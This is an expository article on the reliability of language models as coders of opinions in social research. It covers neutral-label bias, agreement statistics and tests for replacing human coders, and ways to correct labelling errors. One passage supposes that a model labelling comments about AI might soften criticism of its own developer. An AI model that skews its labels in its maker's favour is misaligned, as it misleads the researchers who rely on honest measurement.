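Two researchers have looked for a link between softening and a model's guardrails, the training and settings that stop it from producing offensive or dangerous text. In earlier work, they had GPT-3.5 label posts about the Russia–Ukraine war from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and it labeled most of them neutral. After reviewing the results with subject experts, the researchers changed many of those labels to pro-Russian.

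In *A bias towards neutrality?*, Rogers and Zhang (2025) gave the same posts and prompt to four openly available models: Llama 2 from the United States, Mistral from France, Qwen 1.5 from China and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates. Rogers had compared the models' guardrails in an earlier study by checking how often they refused to complete questions that invited stereotypes, such as "Why are old women". Llama refused most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon.

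Unlike the experts, all four models labelled most of the posts neutral. Llama did so most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon, the same order as for refusals. If guardrails had no effect on neutral labelling, the two rankings would match exactly about one time in 24. The match suggests that guardrails may have an effect, but the models differed only slightly in neutral labelling even though they differed widely in how often they refused.

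Whether the models were wrong is also debatable. The prompt defined neutral posts as those that give "factual updates" without assigning blame. One narrative the experts called pro-Russian was that Hungary refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. Taken alone, this is a factual update. The experts knew which accounts were spreading such stories and how the stories fitted into Russian propaganda, but the models saw only the text. The experts were also correcting labels that GPT-3.5 had already assigned, so their judgements were not independent.

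Some errors reversed a text's stance instead of softening it. One narrative concerned the capture of a Ukrainian who had insulted a dead Russian soldier's mother. The experts considered it pro-Russian. Llama labeled it neutral, but Falcon, which has weak guardrails, labeled it pro-Ukrainian.

### Studies in which models were harsher than people

ChatGPT 4.0 exaggerated the negativity of YouTube comments about the opioid crisis, much as Mistral and Qwen did with hate speech. *Public Health Discussions on Social Media* (Gandy, 2025) compared several automated tools with human coding. People labelled 88% of the comments negative, and ChatGPT labelled 98% negative. But Gandy had removed the neutral and unclear comments beforehand and allowed only two labels, positive or negative, so the study doesn't rule out softening when a neutral label is available.

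In *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach for assessing the accuracy*, five people and a language model labelled 801 Canadian tweets as for, against or neutral towards public health measures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Because the people often disagreed, the researchers used a statistical method that estimates each annotator's accuracy without assuming that any of them is always right.

By their estimate, the model found 63% of the tweets that opposed the measures, slightly more than most of the human annotators, who found between 54% and 61%. It also wrongly labelled 16% of the other tweets as opposed, while no human annotator did this with more than about 6%. Since most tweets were not opposed, these mistakes outnumbered the opposed tweets it missed, so it overstated how common opposition was. A model trained to be agreeable might be expected to play down opposition to public health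 measures instead.

*StanceEval 2026* lists four main kinds of failure, one of which was that systems attributed a stance to posts that had none. This error could inflate the count of dismissive comments as easily as the count of worried ones.

### Does training make models soften opinions?

Kotte, like Rogers and Zhang, considers whether this results from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers adjust the model towards answers that people, or other models, rate as helpful and harmless. This tends to discourage answers that insult people or take sides on a divisive subject. The model may then be less likely to use labels such as "hate speech" or "against", even when they only describe someone else's words. Kotte compares this to social desirability bias in surveys, in which respondents give the answer that sounds most acceptable.

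He suggests that overcorrection could have the same origin, because a model trained to avoid seeming permissive might flag harmless tweets. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If training can lead models to label either too few or too many tweets as harmful, almost any pattern of errors fits the theory.

Comparing prompts provides a rough check on what causes the softening. If it comes from a tendency to give acceptable answers, a reminder about safety should make it worse. The reminder lowered the share of tweets that Mistral labelled "against" abortion by seven points, but it changed Zephyr's share by only three points and slightly raised Qwen's. If the softening comes from the models' training as polite assistants, telling them that they were text-classification functions should have reduced it. That instruction made Mistral's results worse and hardly changed the others'.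 Neither test is conclusive, because a prompt can't undo training.

Neither study isolates the effect of training, a limitation Kotte acknowledges in his own. His three models differ in their architecture, the text they learned from and the way their developers refined them. Rogers and Zhang's four models likewise come from different companies, and may differ in how well they understand Chinese internet slang. A weak model that doesn't understand a post may choose "neutral" because it is the least risky guess, even if the model has no bias towards politeness. *MultiSoc-4D* proposes another cause in its full title, which attributes models' reliance on a few fallback labels to instructions.

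A better experiment would compare the same model before and after its safety training, on the same texts. Researchers could also replace the label "hate speech" with "category B" while keeping the definition. If the model then flagged more texts, the term "hate speech" was probably making it flag fewer.

### How much of this applies to comments about AI risk?

The error rates themselves shouldn't be applied to current models, because Kotte's models were tiny and Bojić and colleagues ran their tests in August 2024. Kotte thinks larger models could soften opinions less because they follow instructions better, or more if their developers trained them harder to be inoffensive. The ContentBench scores show that a weakness with irony can disappear quickly, at least on clear examples.

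Some researchers still use older and smaller models, though. The health care study described earlier, published in 2026, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to save money, and a project with millions of comments may use a small model for the first round of filtering. Researchers who choose such a model should assume it will miss many jokes unless their own checks show otherwise.

Accuracy depends on the subject as well as the model. Abortion has two familiar sides, and a model's training data contains many examples of both. Opinions about AI don't divide as clearly, since a cynical comment can come from someone who fears AI or someone who dismisses it. Jokes about AI also change quickly and often refer to a recent product or scandal that may be missing from the training data. On the other hand, AI may be a less sensitive subject than abortion or war, so models may be less likely to default to a neutral label.

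Even the direction of the overall error is uncertain. Taking dismissive jokes literally would make the public look more afraid of AI, and softening strong opinions would make it look more indifferent. A model that detects hostility too readily might find more cynicism than people expressed.

When labeling comments about AI, a model might also soften criticism of the company that built it, which none of these tests examined. In the analysis of *New York Times* comments described earlier, Claude Fable reported a great deal of distrust of the people behind AI, which is mildly reassuring. But nobody has compared how Claude labels a sneer at Anthropic with how it labels the same sneer at OpenAI.

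## Does agreement with human coders show that the measurement is sound?

Researchers who use a model to label opinions usually defend it by reporting how often it agrees with human coders. Content analysts developed such measures, which they call inter-coder reliability, only to check whether a codebook was clear enough for different people to apply it in the same way. If so, it matters little which of them codes the remaining texts. Otherwise, the researchers can revise the codebook, as Pew did.

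Two coders can agree on a wrong label, as when both take "all hail our robot overlords" as a sincere endorsement. Researchers can also raise agreement without improving any labels, for example by dropping the questions people disagree about, as Imbue did.

### How to discount lucky matches

Percentage agreement is the share of texts to which two coders give the same label. It can be high even if neither coder reads the texts, as Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) show in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?* If each coder applies a label to a random half of the texts, they agree on 50% of them. If each applies it to a random 90%, they agree on 82%.

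Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of texts on which the coders agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Both pairs of inattentive coders would get a kappa of about 0. By a convention from 1977, a kappa of 0.6 or above counts as substantial agreement, and 0.8 or above as nearly perfect.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

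α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the disagreement between the coders, and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle more than two coders, missing labels and ordered categories such as a five-point scale, which is why Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) chose it for *AltRA-Test*, their work on replacing human annotators. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to rely on values of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. Pew's minimum of 0.70 for each code falls in the tentative range.

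### A model that misses most of the dismissive comments

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments are dismissive. A model finds 20 of them and wrongly adds 5 others.

| | Model: dismissive | Model: not dismissive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: dismissive | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Reference: not dismissive | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

The model agrees with the reference labels on 965 comments, or 96.5%. By chance, both labels would be "dismissive" for 5% × 2.5% of the comments and "not dismissive" for 95% × 97.5%, which adds up to 92.75%. Kappa is therefore (0.965 − 0.9275) / (1 − 0.9275), or about 0.52, and alpha is also about 0.52. Researchers commonly call that moderate agreement and publish results based on it, but the model labels 2.5% of the comments dismissive when the true share is 5%.

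Kappa can't be used to detect this because swapping the two annotators doesn't change it. If the reference labels had included 25 dismissive comments and the model's labels 50, with the same 20 in common, kappa would still be 0.52, but the model would have doubled the dismissive share instead of halving it. The next table compares three invented models on the original 1,000 comments.

| Model | Dismissive comments found (of 50) | Wrongly added | Agreement | Kappa | Measured share |
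|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-counter | 20 | 5 | 96.5% | 0.52 | 2.5% |
| Balanced | 27 | 23 | 95.4% | 0.52 | 5.0% |
| Over-counter | 41 | 58 | 93.3% | 0.52 | 9.9% |

The balanced model gets the share of dismissive views exactly right, but it agrees with the reference labels less often than the under-counting model does. Choosing the model with the highest percentage agreement would therefore favor the one that misses half of the dismissive views.

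A few random errors can also lower kappa sharply when a category is rare, because two coders who each apply a label to 1% of texts will agree on 98% of them by chance alone. Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, and Baranski and colleagues report both. The under-counter misses 30 of 50 dismissive comments but has an AC1 of about 0.96, so a study that reported only AC1 would make it look almost perfect.

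Baranski and colleagues also found this kind of distortion in real data. They had three models and three research assistants code messages from three economics experiments, and compared both sets of labels with those of the original researchers. Average kappa was 0.75 between the models and the assistants, and 0.68 between the assistants and the original researchers. On average, the models placed 17.6% of messages in a category, close to the assistants' 16.9%.

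Individual categories were much further apart. The models put 45% of the messages from one experiment into a category that the assistants used for 19%. In another experiment, the models put 21% of the messages into a category that the assistants used for 40%. The averages matched partly because these errors went in opposite directions, as in Kotte's audit. One cause of the errors was that groups of players had invented shorthand, which the assistants understood but the models misread. Agreement on the worst category became substantial once the researchers explained the shorthand in the prompt.

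### What 1,500 people wanted from AI

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) measured agreement on opinions much closer to the subject of AI risk. It used the PRISM survey, which asked 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers to write two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave. The researchers adapted an existing list of human values into a codebook. For each value, a coder recorded whether the respondent wanted it, rejected it or had mixed views.

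One researcher coded all the answers, and so did a language model. A second person independently coded a tenth of them.

| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people, on the 10% sample | 0.49 |
| Person and model, on the same sample | 0.55 |
| Person and model, on all the answers | 0.51 |

The model agreed with a person at least as well as the two people agreed with each other. But it assigned codes more liberally, so its counts were systematically higher. The researchers noticed this by comparing the totals, which the kappas alone would not have shown. The rankings differed less than the counts, and nine of the ten most common values were the same for the person and the model.

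This agreement is evidence that models don't generally leave out what people say. It is less informative about unpopular views, because each kappa is a weighted average over many values. The weights probably reflect how common each value was, in which case the averages depend heavily on values such as truthfulness, which 729 people asked for. Only 38 people rejected guardrails on what AI may say, some of them calling such limits censorship. A model could miss half of those 38 and barely change the average.

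Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also point out that the person who coded all the answers had already seen the model's labels. She had read the answers and coded 400 of them in her own terms before any model was involved, but she noticed that the model's output had made her more alert to one value, obedience. Any such influence would raise her agreement with the model in the comparison on all the answers. The agreement of 0.49 between the two people is less exposed to this problem, because the second person worked without the model's labels.

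### Can a model take a coder's place?

Results like these suggest that if a model agrees with human coders as well as they agree with each other, replacing one of them with the model should do no harm. Gaba and De Cristofaro (2026) make this argument in *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education*, a study of 3,789 Reddit posts. They each labelled 100 posts, as did GPT-4, which then labelled the whole collection. The table shows some of the kappas.

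| Label | Coder A and model | Coder B and model | Coders A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Fear or anxiety | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| AI harms learning | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| AI could help learning | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Average over all labels | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The rule seems fair when the coders disagree this much, but the averages slightly favor the model. They include its scores on posts about AI-writing detectors, the label on which it did best, while the study doesn't report how often the two coders agreed with each other on that label. Without that label, the model's average agreement with coder B falls to 0.44, barely above the 0.42 between the coders.

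Gaba and De Cristofaro tested their GPT-4 relevance filter on a sample of 150 posts, where it agreed very well with a person (kappa 0.85). The filter kept 67% of the sample but only 36% of the full set of 10,435 candidates. The researchers describe the sample as random, but chance can't plausibly explain such a large gap. Either the sample did not resemble the full set or the filter behaved differently in the full run. In both cases, the kappa of 0.85 is weak evidence that the filter removed the right posts from the full set.

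The replacement rule can fail even with a good sample. Suppose two people label the 1,000 comments in the worked example. Like the balanced model, each finds 27 of the 50 dismissive comments and wrongly adds 23, and their mistakes are unrelated. Kappa would be about 0.27 both between the two people and between either person and the under-counter, so the rule would allow the under-counter to replace a person. But the under-counter reports a dismissive share of 2.5%, half the 5.0% that each person reports.

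The human coders make frequent mistakes, which lower their agreement with each other but cancel out in the totals, whereas nearly all of the model's mistakes are omissions, which lower the totals. A kappa of 0.27 is low, but human coders also agree this poorly on difficult labels. Their kappa was 0.24 for "AI could help learning", and the people who rated sarcasm for Bojić and colleagues had an alpha of 0.25.

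Baranski and colleagues describe another way the rule can fail, in which a model learns to imitate a coder instead of judging the text. Suppose two people are each right about 90% of messages and make unrelated mistakes, so they agree on 82%. A model that imitates one of them and gives the same label 82% of the time agrees with that person as often as the other person does. But it repeats most of that person's mistakes and adds its own, so it is right only about 76% of the time. The researchers don't claim that real models fit this description, and nobody knows how closely they do. They use the example to argue that agreement with coders doesn't guarantee accuracy.

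### A formal test for replacing people

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned the replacement argument into a statistical procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The procedure needs at least three people to label perhaps 50 to 100 texts that the model also labels.

1. Leave out one person. For each text, check how many of the remaining people agree with the model, and how many agree with the person left out.
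2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model.
3. Give the model an allowance because it is cheaper, typically 0.1 if the people are crowdworkers and 0.2 if they are experts. The model beats the person if its score is significantly higher than the person's score minus the allowance.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

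For nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed, though some models needed examples in the prompt. No model passed on all ten. For instance, when the models rated answers offering emotional support to queer young people, every model could judge sensitivity, but all of them failed on four of the ten aspects.

The basic version of the test would not detect poor performance on the 50 dismissive comments. Suppose three crowdworkers label all 1,000 comments perfectly. The under-counter matches them on 965 comments, so it trails by 3.5 percentage points. The test allows a gap of 10 points, so the model passes. A model that never used the label "dismissive" would trail by only 5 points and would also pass.

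Calderon and colleagues recognised that lopsided labels are a problem, and they offer modified versions of the test for these and for minority opinions. Researchers studying a rare view would need one of these versions. Calderon and colleagues also prove that a model gets the best possible score on the basic test by always giving the majority's label. If only one person in three recognises a certain kind of joke, a model would score best by never recognising it.

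The newer AltRA-Test, which shares three authors with the original test, corrects for chance. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if a statistical test shows that the replacement increases the coders' disagreement by no more than 10%. Unlike the original test, it doesn't require the same people to label every text.

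This version would reject the under-counting model if the human coders were perfect. Replacing one of them with the model would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.71, and the model would get no allowance because perfect coders never disagree. But if the coders made mistakes in both directions, like those who find 27 and wrongly add 23, the replacement would lower alpha by less than 0.001 from about 0.27. The allowance would be about 0.07, so the model would pass given enough comments.

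In practice, the test is hard to pass. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. One image dataset came with independent correct labels. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as a typical person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. People were right about 94% of those images, so this is good evidence that the test works when people are usually right.

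Agreement between human coders was only 0.20 on a dataset of irony, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test. They also warn that the test can't detect mistakes that a model shares with the coders, so a model can miss the same sarcasm that the coders miss and still pass.

A model can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of coders. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. A similar check for AI opinion could compare coders who follow online arguments about AI with coders who don't, since those who follow them may recognise more of the jokes.

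### When an expert doesn't know who did the coding

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) asked an expert to judge humans and models by the same standard. (This is not the team that analysed Reddit comments about AI and the economy.) Three trained people and five models labelled 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI tool. They used a codebook of 72 items, and each message could receive several codes.

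The researchers measured agreement between two annotators by dividing the number of codes both gave a message by the number at least one of them gave it. Agreement averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models. By the usual reasoning, the lower score means the models did worse.

An education researcher with teaching experience, who had not taken part in the coding, then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing who had produced them. The researcher preferred one side in 515 of the comparisons between a person's codes and a model's. In these, the researcher chose the person's codes 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

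The models varied widely. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of decisive comparisons and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 58%, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from an even split. The expert preferred GPT-4o in only 40%. GPT-4o left 41% of the messages uncoded, while people left 2%. About half of the codes it assigned matched a person's, but it found only 27% of the codes that people assigned. A model that misses this many codes would be a poor choice for finding scattered dismissive remarks.

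On some codes, the human coders agreed with each other but the expert sided with the models. One such code was for work on English reading and writing skills. When only one side had applied it, the expert endorsed 61% of the models' uses and 30% of the human coders'. The researchers conclude that the human coders shared a habit of applying the code too narrowly. Public opinion studies could have the same problem. If human coders use "dismissive" only for explicit denials, a model that also applies it to mockery will agree with them less, even if its labels are better.

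But the expert favored the human coders on codes that depended on unstated intentions. One such code was for tasks that a teacher had adapted to students of different levels. The expert endorsed 86% of the human coders' uses of this code and 27% of the models' uses. Sarcasm also depends on an unstated intention, so this result is a reason to doubt that the models, which tied with people overall, would do as well as people on jokes about AI.

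The study relied on one expert, one codebook and one kind of text. Another expert might have sided with the human coders, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and many results for single codes come from fewer than 20 comparisons. The expert also chose mainly between labels that an annotator had proposed. The expert could choose "neither adequate" when both sides had missed something, but did so only 27 times. Blind judging of this kind can show which side is more often right when the two differ, but it doesn't estimate how many people hold a view.

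### Researchers who reject the whole comparison

All these tests assume that one label for a comment can be better than another. Many qualitative researchers don't accept this for interpretive work. In reflexive thematic analysis, a researcher develops themes through close reading and treats their own background as part of the method. Glessmer (2026) quotes Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed the approach, as saying that it rejects "the notion that coding can ever be accurate". If coding can't be accurate, a kappa of 0.9 between two coders isn't evidence of quality, whether the second coder is a model or a person.

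In December 2025, Braun, Clarke and 417 other researchers from 32 countries published an open letter, *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025). They argue that such analysis requires a human researcher who can reflect on their own position, and that a model can't make meaning from the words it statistically predicts. They also object to AI's environmental harm and to the treatment of the workers who filter its training material.

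Other qualitative researchers replied in the same journal. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, wrote that a complete rejection of the technology rests on a misunderstanding of how researchers now use it and could isolate their field. They want researchers to use it critically and understand its methods. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's concerns about meaning and bias but doesn't think they justify a ban. She distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis in which people remain in charge.

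*Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) describes a study of 371 transcripts of children's classroom discussions in which a model agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time. Goh, who has a commercial interest as the head of a company that sells AI tools for qualitative research, finds the disagreements more interesting. The model had accepted a child's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, and the analysts, who had dismissed it, had to reconsider what they counted as reasoning.

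This is a good argument for using a model as a second reader. The 96% agreement is weaker support, since the under-counter also agreed with the reference labels about 96% of the time. Goh's evidence doesn't settle the dispute either, because the letter's central claim is about what interpretation is, and a high score can't refute that.

The objection applies less directly to studies that report percentages. When Anthropic writes that 11% of its respondents had no concern about AI, it is counting people, and a count can be too high or too low. Someone who believes that coding is never accurate should object to that percentage even if human coders produced it. A narrower version of the objection is still useful. If a sneer can reasonably be read in several ways, its label depends partly on who reads it, and a single model that labels 80,508 interviews reads them all in much the same way. Human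 coders would make more varied mistakes, and their disagreements would show which remarks were open to interpretation.

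## How far can labelling errors change a finding, and can they be corrected?

Opinion studies usually compare groups, such as young people and older people, as well as reporting an overall percentage. Labelling errors can make groups with the same views appear to differ.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 young people and 1,000 older people about AI risk, and 20% of each group is dismissive. A model finds 80% of the dismissive answers from older people but only 60% of those from young people, perhaps because the young joke more. It never labels other answers as dismissive. The model therefore labels 94% of all answers correctly, but the researchers would report that 12% of the young and 16% of the old are dismissive. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between the measured shares of two groups that were alike in only about 1 in 100 studies, so the finding would look solid.

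The same errors can hide a real difference. If 24% of the young and 18% of the old were dismissive, the model's labels would put both at 14.4%.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias" when its errors are related to what the researchers are studying. If 5% of labels are wrong, however, the measured gap between two equally large groups can shift by at most ten percentage points, and many published differences in opinion are smaller than that.

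In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated labelling errors in 10,000 invented patient records, in which a new drug raised the risk of side effects by an amount set at 1.0. An annotator that mislabelled a random 15% of the records produced an estimate of 0.62, which was closer to the true value than the estimates from two annotators that were about 94% accurate. One of these mostly missed side effects in patients who took the drug, which gave 0.37, and the other mostly missed them in patients who didn't, which gave 1.43.

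### Interviews with refugees and their hosts

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) found errors of this kind in real interviews. In 2,407 transcripts, Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their Bangladeshi neighbours talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of these by hand. The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 2 a detailed definition and four worked examples for each code.

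All three models applied most of the codes too often, and they overused some codes more than others. Secular aspirations appeared about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' labels, but about three times as often in GPT-3.5's.

For many of the 19 codes, the models' mistakes were also related to the speaker's characteristics, including refugee status and education. The sociologists' labels showed low educational ambitions more often among refugees than among their hosts. GPT-3.5's labels did not show this difference, but they suggested that parents had lower ambitions when the eldest child was a boy, a pattern the sociologists' labels did not support.

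Small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels did better, showing signs of such bias in only one of the 19 codes. The comparison somewhat favours these classifiers, because the same coders supplied both the training and reference labels, and Ashwin and his co-authors had helped to develop the method. The language models were also early ones and worked from machine translations. Ashwin and colleagues drew the same conclusion in the peer-reviewed 2025 version, whose keywords include the newer Llama 3.

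Some researchers suspect that biases from a model's training data affect how it interprets the interviews. If so, a model trained heavily on programmers' forums might interpret programmers' jokes about AI more accurately than other people's, and a comparison between the two groups would be wrong.

### How often do errors change a conclusion?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how far labelling errors change findings, using 37 labelling tasks from published social science. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels for texts that people had already labelled, with at least five prompts per task. The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether British Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones.

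The researchers tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with each model's labels. They counted the model's conclusion as wrong if only one of the two tests found a statistically significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions. The strongest models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%.

| | Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model | GPT-4o | Random labels |
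|---|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where human labels showed none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 59% | 32% | 93% |
| Reversed a difference that human labels showed | 16% | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong conclusions overall | 50% | 31% | 53% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. By this measure, the very small model's labels were barely better than random ones. GPT-4o's labels missed far fewer real differences but produced false ones just as often.

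The yes-or-no test makes some of these errors look worse than they are. A result just inside the usual significance threshold can be almost identical to one just outside it, but the researchers count the two as contradictory. False findings were most common near the threshold, at close to 70%, but errors were still common far from it. The researchers had also removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, and ambiguous jokes about AI could easily be harder to label than the texts that remained.

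When labels from a model showed a real difference, they usually gave the wrong size for it. Only 2.7% of the real differences detected with GPT-4o's labels had an estimated size within 10% of the size in the human labels.

Baumann and colleagues looked for warning signs that researchers could use to decide when to distrust a result. The strongest was whether the original analysis had found a difference, followed by the task. For some models, more than 65% of conclusions about political ideology were wrong, compared with as few as 5% for humour. A model's accuracy mattered less, and the wording of the prompt hardly mattered. Agreement between human coders did not predict the risk of a wrong conclusion. All the warning signs together explained only 15% of the variation, so a researcher could not use them to reliably identify wrong conclusions.

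The word "hacking" in the title refers to p-hacking, which means changing an analysis until the result is statistically significant. With at least 90 combinations of model and prompt to choose from for each task, a dishonest researcher could have produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed, and reversed the direction of 68% of the real differences. Some of that many attempts will give the desired result by chance, so these percentages measure how easy it would be to cheat rather than how often honest researchers go wrong.

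### Do stronger models solve the problem?

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tested 20 models, each with 11 combinations of prompt and settings. The models were released between August 2025 and May 2026, whereas GPT-4o dates from 2024. The researchers chose questions whose correct total they knew without relying on human coders.

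In one task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. The researchers counted a false effect whenever a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews AI-written. This happened in 23 of nearly 200 usable runs, but never with the five newest models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. One older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled none of the reviews AI-written when it read them one at a time, but 11 to 13 when it read them in batches of ten. Researchers who batch comments to save money should batch them the same way when they test the model.

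In the other task, the models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. They should have chosen the second day about half the time. The researchers counted a rate of at least 53% as a false effect, and 44 runs reached it, but 53 out of 100 is well within chance. Only two runs, both by Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 59%, the level needed for a significant difference in an ordinary test on 100 pairs.

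These results suggest that the newest models produce fewer false effects on simple questions. They provide little evidence about opinions, or about errors that affect one group more than another. Yang and Wang tested eight models on two published studies closer to that problem, but the models were openly available ones, not the strongest commercial ones.

One study was a trial of a reading programme in American schools. Human graders' scores of pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44. Every model's scores also gave a positive effect, but a smaller one, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

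The other study examined Russian state television. Human coders had found that broadcasts linked officials to good economic news more than to bad. Some models found the same, but two of the eight found the reverse. The models disagreed with one another and with the human coders on 29% to 66% of the news fragments, so the task was evidently difficult.

Running several models exposes this kind of instability, and collecting more texts is no substitute. Messing (2026) shows in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that more texts reduce the uncertainty from sampling, but not the uncertainty from choosing one model and one prompt. When models rated the safety of chatbot answers, the choice of model accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average rating, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three models and three prompts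 instead of one of each roughly halved the standard error. But if all three models miss the same joke, they will still agree, and Messing notes that only outside evidence, such as human labels, can show which model is right.

### Working backwards from known error rates

If researchers know how often a model errs, they can calculate what the true share must have been. Rogan and Gladen published the usual formula in 1978, for medical screening tests. It uses two error rates:

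- Sensitivity is another word for recall, the share of dismissive comments that the model finds.
- Specificity is the share of all other comments that the model correctly leaves out.

The comments that a model labels dismissive are a mixture of correct finds and false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets this out as an equation:

measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

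Solving it for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The under-counting model from the previous section found 20 of the 50 dismissive comments, so its sensitivity is 0.40. It wrongly labelled 5 of the other 950 as dismissive, so its specificity is 945/950, or about 0.9947. In total it labelled 25 of the 1,000 comments as dismissive, or 2.5%. The formula gives (0.025 + 0.9947 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.9947 − 1), which is 0.0197 / 0.3947, or 5%, the true share.

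That result was guaranteed because the error rates came from the same 1,000 comments. The formula is useful when researchers apply those error rates to comments nobody has labelled by hand. If the same model labelled 4% of 100,000 new comments dismissive, the corrected share would be 8.8%.

Small mistakes in the error rates can change the corrected share a lot. If the specificity were 98.5% instead of 99.5%, the correction would change the original 2.5% to 2.6% instead of 5%. The sensitivity is even harder to estimate for a rare view, because the estimate depends only on the dismissive comments in the test set. With 50 of them and a measured sensitivity of 40%, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 26% to 54%. That uncertainty alone gives a corrected share of anywhere from roughly 4% to 8%.

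The problem gets worse as the denominator shrinks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1. At exactly 1, the model labels comments "dismissive" at the same rate whether or not they are, so its labels contain no information about which comments are dismissive, and the formula divides by zero.

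The formula also requires the error rates to be the same in the new material as in the test set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to study peer review, with a model judging whether 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviews were similar. A test set of 164 pairs gave a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers also applied these rates to pairs written entirely by people, although the test set contained none. They called the assumption that the rates would hold for such pairs plausible but untested.

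A correction that applies one error rate to every group can make a false finding worse. In the example of young and older respondents, the model's average sensitivity is 70%. Dividing both measured shares, 12% and 16%, by 0.7 gives about 17% and 23%, which widens the false gap from 4 points to about 6. Dividing each share by that group's own sensitivity, 0.6 or 0.8, gives 20% for both groups.

### Correcting with a random sample

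Researchers can have people label a random sample of the same collection instead of borrowing error rates from elsewhere. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for this that makes no assumptions about how the model works or where it goes wrong.

For a percentage, it takes three steps:

1. The model labels the whole collection. Suppose it labels 2.5% of 100,000 comments dismissive.
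2. People label a random sample of 1,000 without seeing the model's labels. Suppose they label 5.2% of the sample dismissive, while the model labels 2.7% of it dismissive.
3. The model was 2.5 percentage points too low in the sample, so the researchers add 2.5 points to its overall figure. The corrected share is 5.0%.

The full estimator includes a weight, w, for how much to rely on the model:

corrected share = w × M + (h − w × m)

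M is the model's share in the collection, m is its share in the sample, and h is the human coders' share in the sample. The estimator is the calculation above when w is 1 and reduces to the human share when w is 0. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimator is unbiased for any w fixed in advance, even if the model is badly biased, and that a well-chosen w makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone.

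Correcting for labelling errors widens the margin of error. A researcher who ignored these errors in 100,000 model labels would report 2.5%, give or take 0.1 points, which is very precise but wrong. The corrected estimate of 5.0% has a margin of about 1.1 points, because the correction depends on only 1,000 comments.

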